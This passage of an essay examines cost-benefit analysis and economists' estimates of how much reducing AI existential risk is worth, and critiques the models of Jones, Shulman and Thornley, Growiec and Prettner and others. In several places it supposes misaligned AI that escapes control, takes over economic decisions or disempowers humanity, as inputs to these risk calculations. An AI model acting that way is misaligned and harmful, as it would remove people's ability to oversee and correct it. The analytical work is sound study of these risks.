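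Most people don't seem to want citizens to decide alone, either. *The public's preferred level of involvement in local policy-making* (Haesevoets, Roets and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,470 people, in which the most popular arrangement gave citizens and government equal roles.

### Defending the standard method as a procedure

Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis concede most of what Sen says about its moral theory. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler and Posner (1999) reject the traditional claim that governments should satisfy as many preferences as possible, whatever those preferences are. They defend the method as a reasonable way to raise overall welfare when people's preferences are undistorted, or when analysts can reconstruct what those preferences would be without the distortion. They add that it constrains agencies that might otherwise judge projects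 badly.

A crude rule can be the better choice when some officials are biased. Suppose a flexible method gives the right answer 90% of the time when an honest official applies it and 50% of the time when a biased one does, while a crude rule is right 80% of the time whoever applies it. The crude rule is then right more often overall if more than a quarter of officials are biased. The argument is weaker if the crude rule's mistakes repeatedly harm the same people, as when choosing sites by willingness to pay puts every reservoir in a poor valley.

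Reconstructing preferences also brings discretion back, since somebody has to decide which preferences are distorted. Rose-Ackerman proposes using criminal law as a guide, so an analyst would ignore any gain from an act the state treats as a crime. This standard is already set by statute, like the compensation awards that the 1946 subcommittee used for deaths.

In Sinden's summary, Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that ordinary people judge dangers badly, that interest groups exploit this, and that the method makes officials look at the consequences as a whole. For example, after a flood has filled the news for a month, a government may spend far more per life saved on dams than on dangerous road junctions, and a table of costs and benefits would show the difference. Sunstein also hopes that people with different politics can agree to use the method without agreeing on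 why. Such incompletely theorised agreements made Sen hesitate to demand explicit reasons.

Sinden replies that when the figures are as imprecise as those for arsenic, interest groups will exploit the analysis instead. This is a good answer when a policy could pass or fail within the range of estimates. It is weaker when a government could save a hundred times as many lives for the same money elsewhere, because no plausible choice of values would erase so large a difference.

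In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argue that life, health and nature have no meaningful price. One of their objections, as Mouter and colleagues summarise it, is that analysts take values from private decisions and apply them to public ones, where people may value the same effect differently. For example, a worker who accepts a riskier job for an extra $1,000 a year has not agreed that a factory may poison the neighbours' water at the same price per death.

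Porter's argument favours rules in general, not prices in particular, so it counts less against absolute limits than it might seem to. A limit of so many micrograms of arsenic per litre is as public and as easy to check as a net present value, and a company can't get round it by hiring a better economist. Sinden defends absolute limits partly for this reason, saying that they reduce the advantage well-funded companies have over a scattered public. But someone still has to choose the number. A stricter limit usually costs more, so the choice implies a judgement about how much safety is worth, even if the agency never states it.

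Rose-Ackerman would keep cost-benefit analysis but use it for less. An agency would have to carry one out only if all of these conditions held:

- The regulation corrects a market failure, such as pollution that a company has no reason to count among its costs.
- It affects the economy by more than $100 million a year.
- The businesses it regulates are small compared with the whole economy.
- Most of its effects arrive within 50 years, or a later government could reverse it.

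For a regulation with other aims, such as fairness or relief from poverty, the agency would look for the cheapest way to reach a goal that politicians had set. Agencies would not apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change, nuclear waste or the loss of species, because these could irreversibly harm later generations. Where they did apply it, they would test whether the preferred option remains preferred under different discount rates and values of life. If it does, nobody needs to settle the philosophical questions.

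The proposal moves some of the discretion to deciding which regulations belong in the category. A company that dislikes a regulation will argue that the regulation merely corrects a market failure and needs a full analysis, while campaigners will say that it concerns justice. Still, people can take part in that argument without advanced training in economics.

### How much of the conflict is real

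Much of the conflict between open valuation and fixed rules disappears when an authority fixes the range of values in advance. For two decades, a federal rule required agencies to show results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. This made economists' disagreement about the rate visible, as Sen would want, and prevented an agency from choosing only the rate that made its own regulation look better. A similar rule could require every analysis to show results with displacement valued at $10,000, $45,000 and $80,000 a person.

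A rule can also require agencies to report what they cannot price. American agencies have had to do so since 1981, but readers have often treated the unpriced effects as zero. Requiring a break-even figure for every unpriced effect that the agency calls important would probably work better. An agency could still avoid this requirement by calling an effect unimportant, but its critics could see that and object.

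The final choice is harder to fix by rule. Suppose the law required the agency, when two options remain, to pick the one that could turn out worse than the other by the smaller amount. With displacement valued at between $10,000 and $80,000 a person, the small dam could be up to $50 million worse than the large one, and the large dam up to $55 million worse than the small one, so the agency would have to build the small dam. If the upper limit were $75,000, the large dam could be at most $47.5 million worse, and the agency would have to build that one. Everyone with an interest in the dam would then lobby over the upper limit.

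Someone other than the people who want to build should therefore set the limits, and should do so before anyone knows which projects they will favour. Rose-Ackerman proposes a similar separation, in which the White House would go on reviewing individual regulations while an office outside its control, perhaps within Congress's audit agency, would develop the methods. Such an office could still be wrong, and its experts might share blind spots, but it would have less reason to favour a particular dam.

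The two positions conflict over Sen's iterative valuation, in which people revise their weights after seeing the ranking. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a Dutch exercise on home heating that illustrates the case for revision. Participants who had said that low costs mattered most still generally chose individual heating systems, which cost more. They may have learned something about their priorities when they saw the real options, in which case an analyst who held them to their first answers would get their wishes wrong. But a suspicious family can't tell whether an agency that revises its weights has learned something or rigged the result.

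One compromise is to revise the weights only between projects. An agency could publish what it learned from the families it displaced and use new weights for every later dam. Nobody could then accuse it of changing the weights to rescue a particular dam, but the families already displaced would have lost their homes under the old weights. The compromise also requires a later decision in which to use what the government has learned, and there may not be one after the irreversible harms that Rose-Ackerman would exclude from cost-benefit analysis.

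## Economists' estimates of what reducing AI's existential risk is worth

Several economists have applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction, the extreme case of the irreversible harms that Rose-Ackerman would exclude from such analysis. Many AI researchers and company leaders say advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Economists have asked how much a society should spend to reduce that risk, and how much of it to accept in return for the wealth and health that AI might bring.

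The simplest estimate values a statistical life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to one person. About 340 million people live in the United States, so removing a 1% risk of everyone dying would be worth $34 trillion to them, more than the country produces in a year.

A government can also run the calculation backwards, as a break-even analysis. Suppose it spends $300 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP. At $10 million each, 340 million lives come to $3.4 quadrillion, so:

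$300 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.000088, or about 0.009 percentage points

At $10 million per life, spending $300 billion is worth it if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about one chance in 11,000. At $5 million per life, the reduction would have to be twice as large. It is debatable whether a value measured on small risks to individuals applies to extinction. Even if it does, the calculation doesn't show whether $300 billion would reduce the risk that much, which is what most of the disagreement over spending is about.

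### Jones's spending model

The Covid-19 pandemic persuaded the Stanford economist Charles Jones that standard economics could help value a reduction in AI's existential risk, a problem he had at first thought too open-ended. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, mostly because people cut back their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a comparable effort might be worthwhile.

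Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount of output to give up. The 0.3% is also roughly the share of Americans who died despite the response, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the lost output prevented.

His model has one representative person and one danger. The person spends a share of income on safety every year for ten years, after which the danger either kills everyone or passes for good. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. The best share is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as a dollar of ordinary consumption. With s for that share, Jones writes the condition as:

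s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, v is about 180. Jones assumes a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, which he regards as low, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP a year.

The full model describes how money reduces the risk. Some of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending, and each further dollar removes less of the rest:

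remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the part of it that money can remove. ξ is the fraction of that part that one whole year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten. The table gives Jones's answers when he changes one assumption at a time.

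| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 15.8% |
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5% or 2% | 8.3% or 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% or 80% | 5.9% or 20.8% |
| Fraction of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 20% or 80% | 7.2% or 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million or $15 million | 8.3% or 20.2% |
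| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 or 20 | 16.9% or 10.2% |
| Future people who count | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

If safety spending is more effective, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller amount is enough to remove most of the risk. The share also falls if spending is less effective, because each dollar then removes less risk.

Nobody knows the right value for any of these assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew each one at random from a range, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

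### What ten years of spending costs

These shares look much too high on the paper's own assumptions. In the baseline, spending can remove up to half of a 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than the average dollar, but even they buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety each, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. The model's optimum is instead 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or nearly 1.6 years' GDP in total.

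The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he divides the value of a life by only one year's consumption to get v. Because the person gives up part of ten years' consumption, v should be about 18 instead of 180.

Putting the full cost into the same equation reduces every share in the table to zero except the last, which falls to about 5%. A rough calculation suggests that more than four in five of the simulated cases would then justify no spending, compared with a third in the paper. The quick estimate of 1.8% a year becomes 0.18%, or about $55 billion. These numbers come from the March 2025 working paper. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson reported the same result in January 2026, putting 1% at more than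 $310 billion.

Spending a lot can still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. With the cost counted in full and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% at a 5% risk and the original 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, though the survey didn't ask specifically about the next ten years.

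The baseline implies that the first $300 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, well short of the 0.009 needed to break even. If that spending were two and a half times as effective, it would repay its cost even at a 1% risk. It could easily be that effective, since few people work on the problem and the best projects may still lack money. But Jones has no data on what safety spending achieves. He chose one half for ξ as a middle value and then tried others.

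### Shulman and Thornley on ordinary government practice

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion by a more conventional method. They address longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's distant future should go well. Longtermists often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use that argument, because many people reject it and it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

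They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They take their estimates of risk over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for pandemics and 10% for AI. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, each person would have a five in nine chance of dying in it. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

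They then cost a list of measures, such as prototype vaccines, better laboratory safety, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the total for the United States at under $400 billion over ten years and assume that the measures would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
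- Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
- At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If it all arrives at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures pass a cost-benefit test, with a benefit about 1.6 times their cost. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans alive today would gain 80% of the years of life saved. That share alone is worth $517 billion, which is more than the measures cost, so they would pass even if benefits to future generations and foreigners were not counted.

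The other choices are cautious. The benefit is over 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which the two consider more realistic. Most of the increase comes from the larger reduction. The measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points with the cautious values and about 0.025 points with the more generous ones.

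The weak point is again the estimate of how effective the measures would be. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the figure is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement.

The total is also a poor guide to spending on AI, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of their roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. Most of the rest would go to preparing for pandemics, including $122 billion for a system that looks for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. On the cautious values, the AI portion would repay its cost if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Ten billion dollars over a decade would be at least ten times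 the current spending they cite, which is under $100 million a year. Spending 1% of GDP a year for the same decade would be about 300 times as much, so the two papers agree that spending is too low but differ widely on the budget.

Shulman and Thornley do include distant generations in their analysis, as something that people alive now may want to pay to help. If Americans were each willing to give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. The analysis counts this willingness to pay in the same way as the value people put on a wilderness they will never visit.

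### Airbags and computing power

In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers explained Jones's work to a general audience in the first column of a new newsletter, Platypus Economics. He begins with airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, at a cost of $1.2 million per life saved. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is about $50 billion a year. Wolfers argues that the same reasoning should be applied to AI safety and that the country should spend much more on it.

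The comparison explains the method well, but airbags are an unusually easy case because investigators can examine thousands of crashes a year with and without them. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so nobody knows whether safety research costs $1 million or $1 billion per expected life saved. To be as cost-effective as airbags, $300 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of everyone dying by about 0.07 percentage points, eight times the break-even figure.

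In a follow-up column, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers considers the objection that slowing AI down would endanger the money invested in it. He replies that a few trillion dollars are minor next to stakes of quadrillions or quintillions. Valuing the lives of all 8 billion people alive at $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion, so reaching quintillions requires counting future people or assuming a much richer future.

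*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) tries to describe what spending on safety would achieve. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes its models more capable, and research that makes them safer. At full speed, the company gives 45% to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and after 18 months it has AI that outperforms top human experts. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger, so early work protects more than late work.

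In Gan's model, a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. The move lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Safety work is much cheaper here than in Jones's baseline, where spending a whole year's national output removes only a quarter of the risk. Gan's numbers depend on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as conditional on its judgements about risk. Two models with invented but defensible assumptions can therefore give very different estimates of how much safety a dollar buys.

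Gan also asks whether capability research or paying customers should give up the computing power. Taking it from capability research delays better models, but gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new danger arrives. Which source is cheaper depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could use once the research is finished. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source.

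Companies have little reason to make that choice on their own. Jones told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, since each may think that slowing down alone would leave the danger in place and let someone less careful take the lead. He suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

The spending model assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether a society should use it at all. In the paper's example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones calls such risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how the trade-off works.

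A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI therefore costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. It brings a gain of 10%, so it is worth continuing. But as people grow richer, they would give up more consumption for a year of life. When that year is worth ten times their annual consumption, the cost equals the gain and it is time to stop.

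How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. The elasticity behind distributional weights measures this, here by comparing richer people in the future with people today. At an elasticity of 1, which economists call log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period.

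At an elasticity of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, one more year of AI costs 12% of consumption and gains 10%, so society should never start, even with log utility. Wolfers describes the one-in-three gamble and explains that it looks terrible if extra wealth eventually stops improving life. Whether the gamble looks worthwhile depends just as much on the 1% yearly risk, which is an invented figure.

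In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. If everyone survives, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and it may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking. The row for 1.4 applies Jones's formula to the elasticity in the 2023 US guidance, since withdrawn.

| Elasticity | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
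|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 36% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If lives stay the same length, raising the elasticity from 1 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 2%. At an elasticity of 2, a year of life at today's American income scores 6 on Jones's scale, and a year of infinite wealth scores 7. Growth can therefore add at most 1, while extinction would lose all 6. At an elasticity of 1 or below, the possible gain has no limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and most economists assume an elasticity above 1.

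The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives. At the discount rate Jones uses, halving the death rate increases discounted years of life by a third. That would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became any richer, which is why all the figures in the third column are above 25%.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a much lower discount rate, infinite consumption and an elasticity of 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3% if AI does nothing for health, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths keep the population growing. In a simpler example without discounting, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

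All of these figures are based on a now-or-never choice. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, though people would go on dying in the meantime of diseases AI might have cured. A later extension of the paper for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, calculated how long a pause should last. After an error in its code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all. If a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, a society willing to accept a 29% risk would still usually do better to wait.

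### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner (2025) find almost no existential risk acceptable in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026. They imagine an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. Consumption then grows by as much as 30% a year forever if the AI's aims fit human welfare, but everyone dies if they don't. Without the takeover, growth continues at 1.75%.

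In their preferred case, with an elasticity of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner acting for humanity should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. The limit is 45% at an elasticity of 1 and about 0.001% at 2. They also find that the gamble would be worth taking even if extinction were certain, provided it came no sooner than 42 years later at an elasticity of 1, 196 years at 1.5 and 379 years at 2. The discount rate matters much less. At an elasticity of 1.5, the limit on immediate risk stays between 0.08% and 0.28% for discount rates from 0.2% to 5%.

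Jones calculates an acceptable risk of 4.9% at an elasticity of 2, while Growiec and Prettner calculate about 0.001%, even though they assume faster growth. The difference comes from the value they assign to life at the start. Jones sets this so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with the $10 million figure. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. Given American consumption of $56,000 a year, this would imply that a person could survive on little more than a dollar a year.

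People that far above the minimum have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. At an elasticity of 1.5, a year of life is worth more than 400 years' consumption, about 70 times Jones's value. Using Jones's value in the same formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The very low limits therefore depend on an assumption that conflicts with the evidence governments use to value safety, and the paper's tables don't vary it.

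Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the danger, assuming nobody can stop AI. People would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This estimate uses an elasticity of 1, where the starting level matters less. With Jones's value of life, the share would still be about 80%.

The figure is less strange than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year would recover from an 87.5% cut in about seven years. The payment would therefore delay great wealth by only that long. If growth after the takeover were 5%, people would still pay 71%. For smaller dangers, a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk after 50 years, they would pay 25% at 30% growth, and at least 12% in every case the paper considers.

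These percentages are estimates of what complete safety would be worth, not of how much a government should spend. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal" is plausible, given how little anyone spends now, but their model has no equivalent of Jones's ξ. If money could remove only a hundredth of the risk, people would pay only for that reduction.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection: this kind of work, including both of Jones's papers, assumes that a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would harm people, without considering its incentives. Such an AI might have reasons to help people, or at least to leave them alive. The objection doesn't affect the formulas, but it could change the risk entered into them. If there is a 10% chance of building an AI with the wrong aims, and only half of such AIs would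 kill everyone, the risk of extinction is 5%. In Jones's spending model, with all ten years of cost included, that would lower the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8% to 8.3%.

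## What the AI estimates leave out

The estimates of what AI safety is worth are based on comparing the deaths it might prevent with what people could otherwise consume. Sen's tests show what this comparison omits. Some omissions make reducing the risk look less valuable than it is, some make it look more valuable, and a few make it unclear what the figure means.

### One large risk instead of many small ones

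The $10 million value of a statistical life is estimated from the choices of people who face small risks separately. A roofer accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal fall, and if the roofer dies, the rest of the town survives. The risk of extinction from AI may be far larger, and everyone faces it together.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* calls the measure "highly imperfect" for high probabilities of death, because people would pay much more to avoid them. Most people couldn't afford to. An American who spends $56,000 a year for 40 years spends $2.24 million in all, so they couldn't pay $10 million even to escape certain death. The sum a person would want in return for accepting the danger isn't limited by what they can afford. The table assumes that equal percentage changes in lifetime spending matter equally, and that small risks are valued at the usual rate.

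| Risk of death | $10 million × risk | Most a person would pay to remove it | Least a person would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $98,000 | $103,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $0.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $2 million | $192 million |

At a 1% risk the three figures nearly agree, so economists can reasonably multiply the risk by $10 million if the theory holds that far beyond the wage data. At 50% the compensation is almost a hundred times the payment. Using $10 million for a large risk therefore gives too high a figure if people must pay for their own safety, and too low a figure if companies must pay people to accept the risk.

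The other difference is that everyone would die together. If 340 million Americans each faced a separate 1% risk, about 3.4 million would die, and the survivors would raise the orphans and keep the hospitals open. A 1% chance that all of them die has the same expected number of deaths and the same $34 trillion value. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, separates the two cases in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), with a standard formula for social welfare:

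W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here E is the expected value, ρ is the discount rate and u(cₜ) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t. Sₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression lowers cₜ for some years, but extinction sets Sₜ to 0 permanently.

Allowing for this mostly raises the figure. Even when most people survive a disaster, the deaths it causes do more harm than the same number of separate deaths. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that people would give up 10% or more of their yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because a pandemic can also wreck the economy. But money spent on preventing one catastrophe is not available for the next, which lowers the figure and means analysts can't value AI, pandemics and nuclear war separately and add up the results.

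### Whose lives count

Counting people outside the United States raises the estimated benefit of AI safety spending. If only Americans are counted, $300 billion of spending breaks even when it lowers the risk of everyone dying by one chance in 11,000. If all 8 billion people are counted at $10 million each, a reduction of about one chance in 270,000 is enough. Many people abroad could not pay at American rates, but even at an average of $2 million per foreigner, the total value of the lives at risk is 5.5 times the value for Americans alone.

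Counting future people raises the value of survival further. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, the value triples, because he counts a newborn's whole life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The lecture published by the Australian Treasury mentions an estimate of a billion billion future people for each person who has ever lived. If they all count fully, almost any policy with the slightest chance of preventing extinction passes a cost-benefit test, whatever it costs, and the figure no longer helps anyone choose between policies. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so people who never come to exist lose nothing and the value of survival does not rise.

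Discounting doesn't settle the matter. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposed a zero rate for irreversible harm in its comments on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4. The argument for discounting that money invested today will grow doesn't hold for something destroyed for good. LawAI also notes that Britain's official discount rate includes an allowance for a catastrophe that would wipe out the returns from every policy. An analyst who uses such a rate to value a policy against extinction assumes that the risk of catastrophe is fixed, when the policy would change that risk.

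The estimates give AI systems no standing. Including them could lower the value of preventing human extinction or even make it negative. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, describes this danger in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. If AI systems can feel pleasure, and get more of it than people do from each unit of electricity, the theory favours giving them the resources. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster.

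Suppose the human future counts for 100 and a future full of contented AI systems counts for 10,000. A rule that cuts the risk of human extinction by 5 percentage points gains 5. If it also makes the AI future 1 percentage point less likely, it loses 100. Hendrycks notes that Nick Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the danger to intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", the danger to humans. Human extinction and replacement by happy machines would be a disaster only in the second sense.

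Hendrycks argues that such views are common enough at AI companies to amount to an insider threat. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. It also lists marriages, shared houses and jobs that connect Anthropic's staff with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

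This is weak evidence about what anyone would do. Critch's number is one person's estimate, and Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people named wants humanity to end. Utilitarians also have a strong reason to fear an AI that escapes control, because it would pursue whatever goals its training had given it, and those might not include anyone's happiness. Hendrycks criticises Carl Shulman's paper with Bostrom on digital minds, but Shulman and Thornley also made the case for governments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on preventing catastrophes. An unpopular conclusion also doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

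Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. That would give humans more weight than machines, but it could also justify giving foreigners less weight. Hendrycks has a stronger objection, that a few employees shouldn't decide for everyone how much AI systems count. A public analysis could give AI systems no weight and then state how much weight would reverse the result. In the example, the AI future would have to count for more than 500, or five times the human one.

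Economists face this problem too. Noah Smith, who trained as an economist, writes in Noahpinion's *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* that nearly all of modern economics rests on the idea of giving people what they want. His utility monster is a single greedy person who keeps getting more while everyone else stays on the edge of starvation.

### Who gains, and who agreed to the risk

Jones's models have one representative person, who gets the wealth from AI and also bears the danger. In reality, far fewer people may share the gains than bear the risk. In the second column for Platypus Economics, Wolfers expects that in an unregulated market most of the gains would go to whoever owns the scarce inputs, possibly a single monopolist. Asked how society should share them, he replies that "should" is a matter of ethics, on which his PhD in economics gives him no more authority than any other voter.

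The distribution of the gains greatly affects the estimates. Suppose everyone starts with the same income and AI doubles total consumption. With an elasticity of 1, and a year of life worth six years' consumption as in Jones's work, an equal share of the gain would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 10%. If 1% of people receive the whole gain, the average increase in wellbeing is a fifteenth as large, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.8%. The other 99% gain nothing and have no reason to accept any risk. Ignoring distribution therefore makes the danger look more acceptable and safety less valuable.

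The benefits of better medicine might be shared more evenly than profits. In Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, Wolfers observes that if AI cures enough diseases, a person's overall chance of dying could fall even with some risk of catastrophe. But the trade-off also depends on the person. An 85-year-old with cancer may sensibly take a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and neither can opt out.

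The roofer took the job, gets the extra pay and can resign, but nobody has asked most of the world whether it accepts the risks of AI. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that it and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Smith (2026) makes a similar complaint with an imaginary salesman, whose microwave cooks perfectly but leaves the buyer's family unable to work and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. A householder who refused to buy one would still die if the neighbours' microwaves went wrong.

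The compensation test can't replace consent here. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so any payment would have to come first. At $103,000 per person, the figure in the table above, compensating every American for a 1% risk would cost about $35 trillion. If the companies and their investors could not raise that sum from the expected gains, the project would fail the version of the test that gives people a right not to be endangered.

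But unanimous consent is too strict a rule. It would also forbid airports and chemical plants, and people dying of a disease that AI might cure have not agreed to a delay. Societies usually let a legislature set a limit instead, and hold companies to it. A cost-benefit analysis can help the legislature choose that limit, but a favourable result doesn't give a company permission to go ahead on its own.

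### Control, power and altered preferences

Some bad outcomes of advanced AI would leave everybody alive. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a survey that asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The value of a statistical life applies only to extinction. Suppose the combined risk is 10%, made up of 4% for extinction and 6% for disempowerment. An analyst who enters 10% as the risk of death treats disempowerment as equal to death, while entering 4% leaves disempowerment out. If people think disempowerment is half as bad as dying, the right figure is 7%, which is the 4% plus half of the 6%.

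The growth models leave out the loss of freedom, which is a more serious gap. In Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and consumption soars. People might be rich in that world and still have no way to change its course. Sen would call this a loss of freedom even if they never wanted to change anything. Counting that loss would make the outcome less valuable, and so lower the extinction risk worth accepting to reach it.

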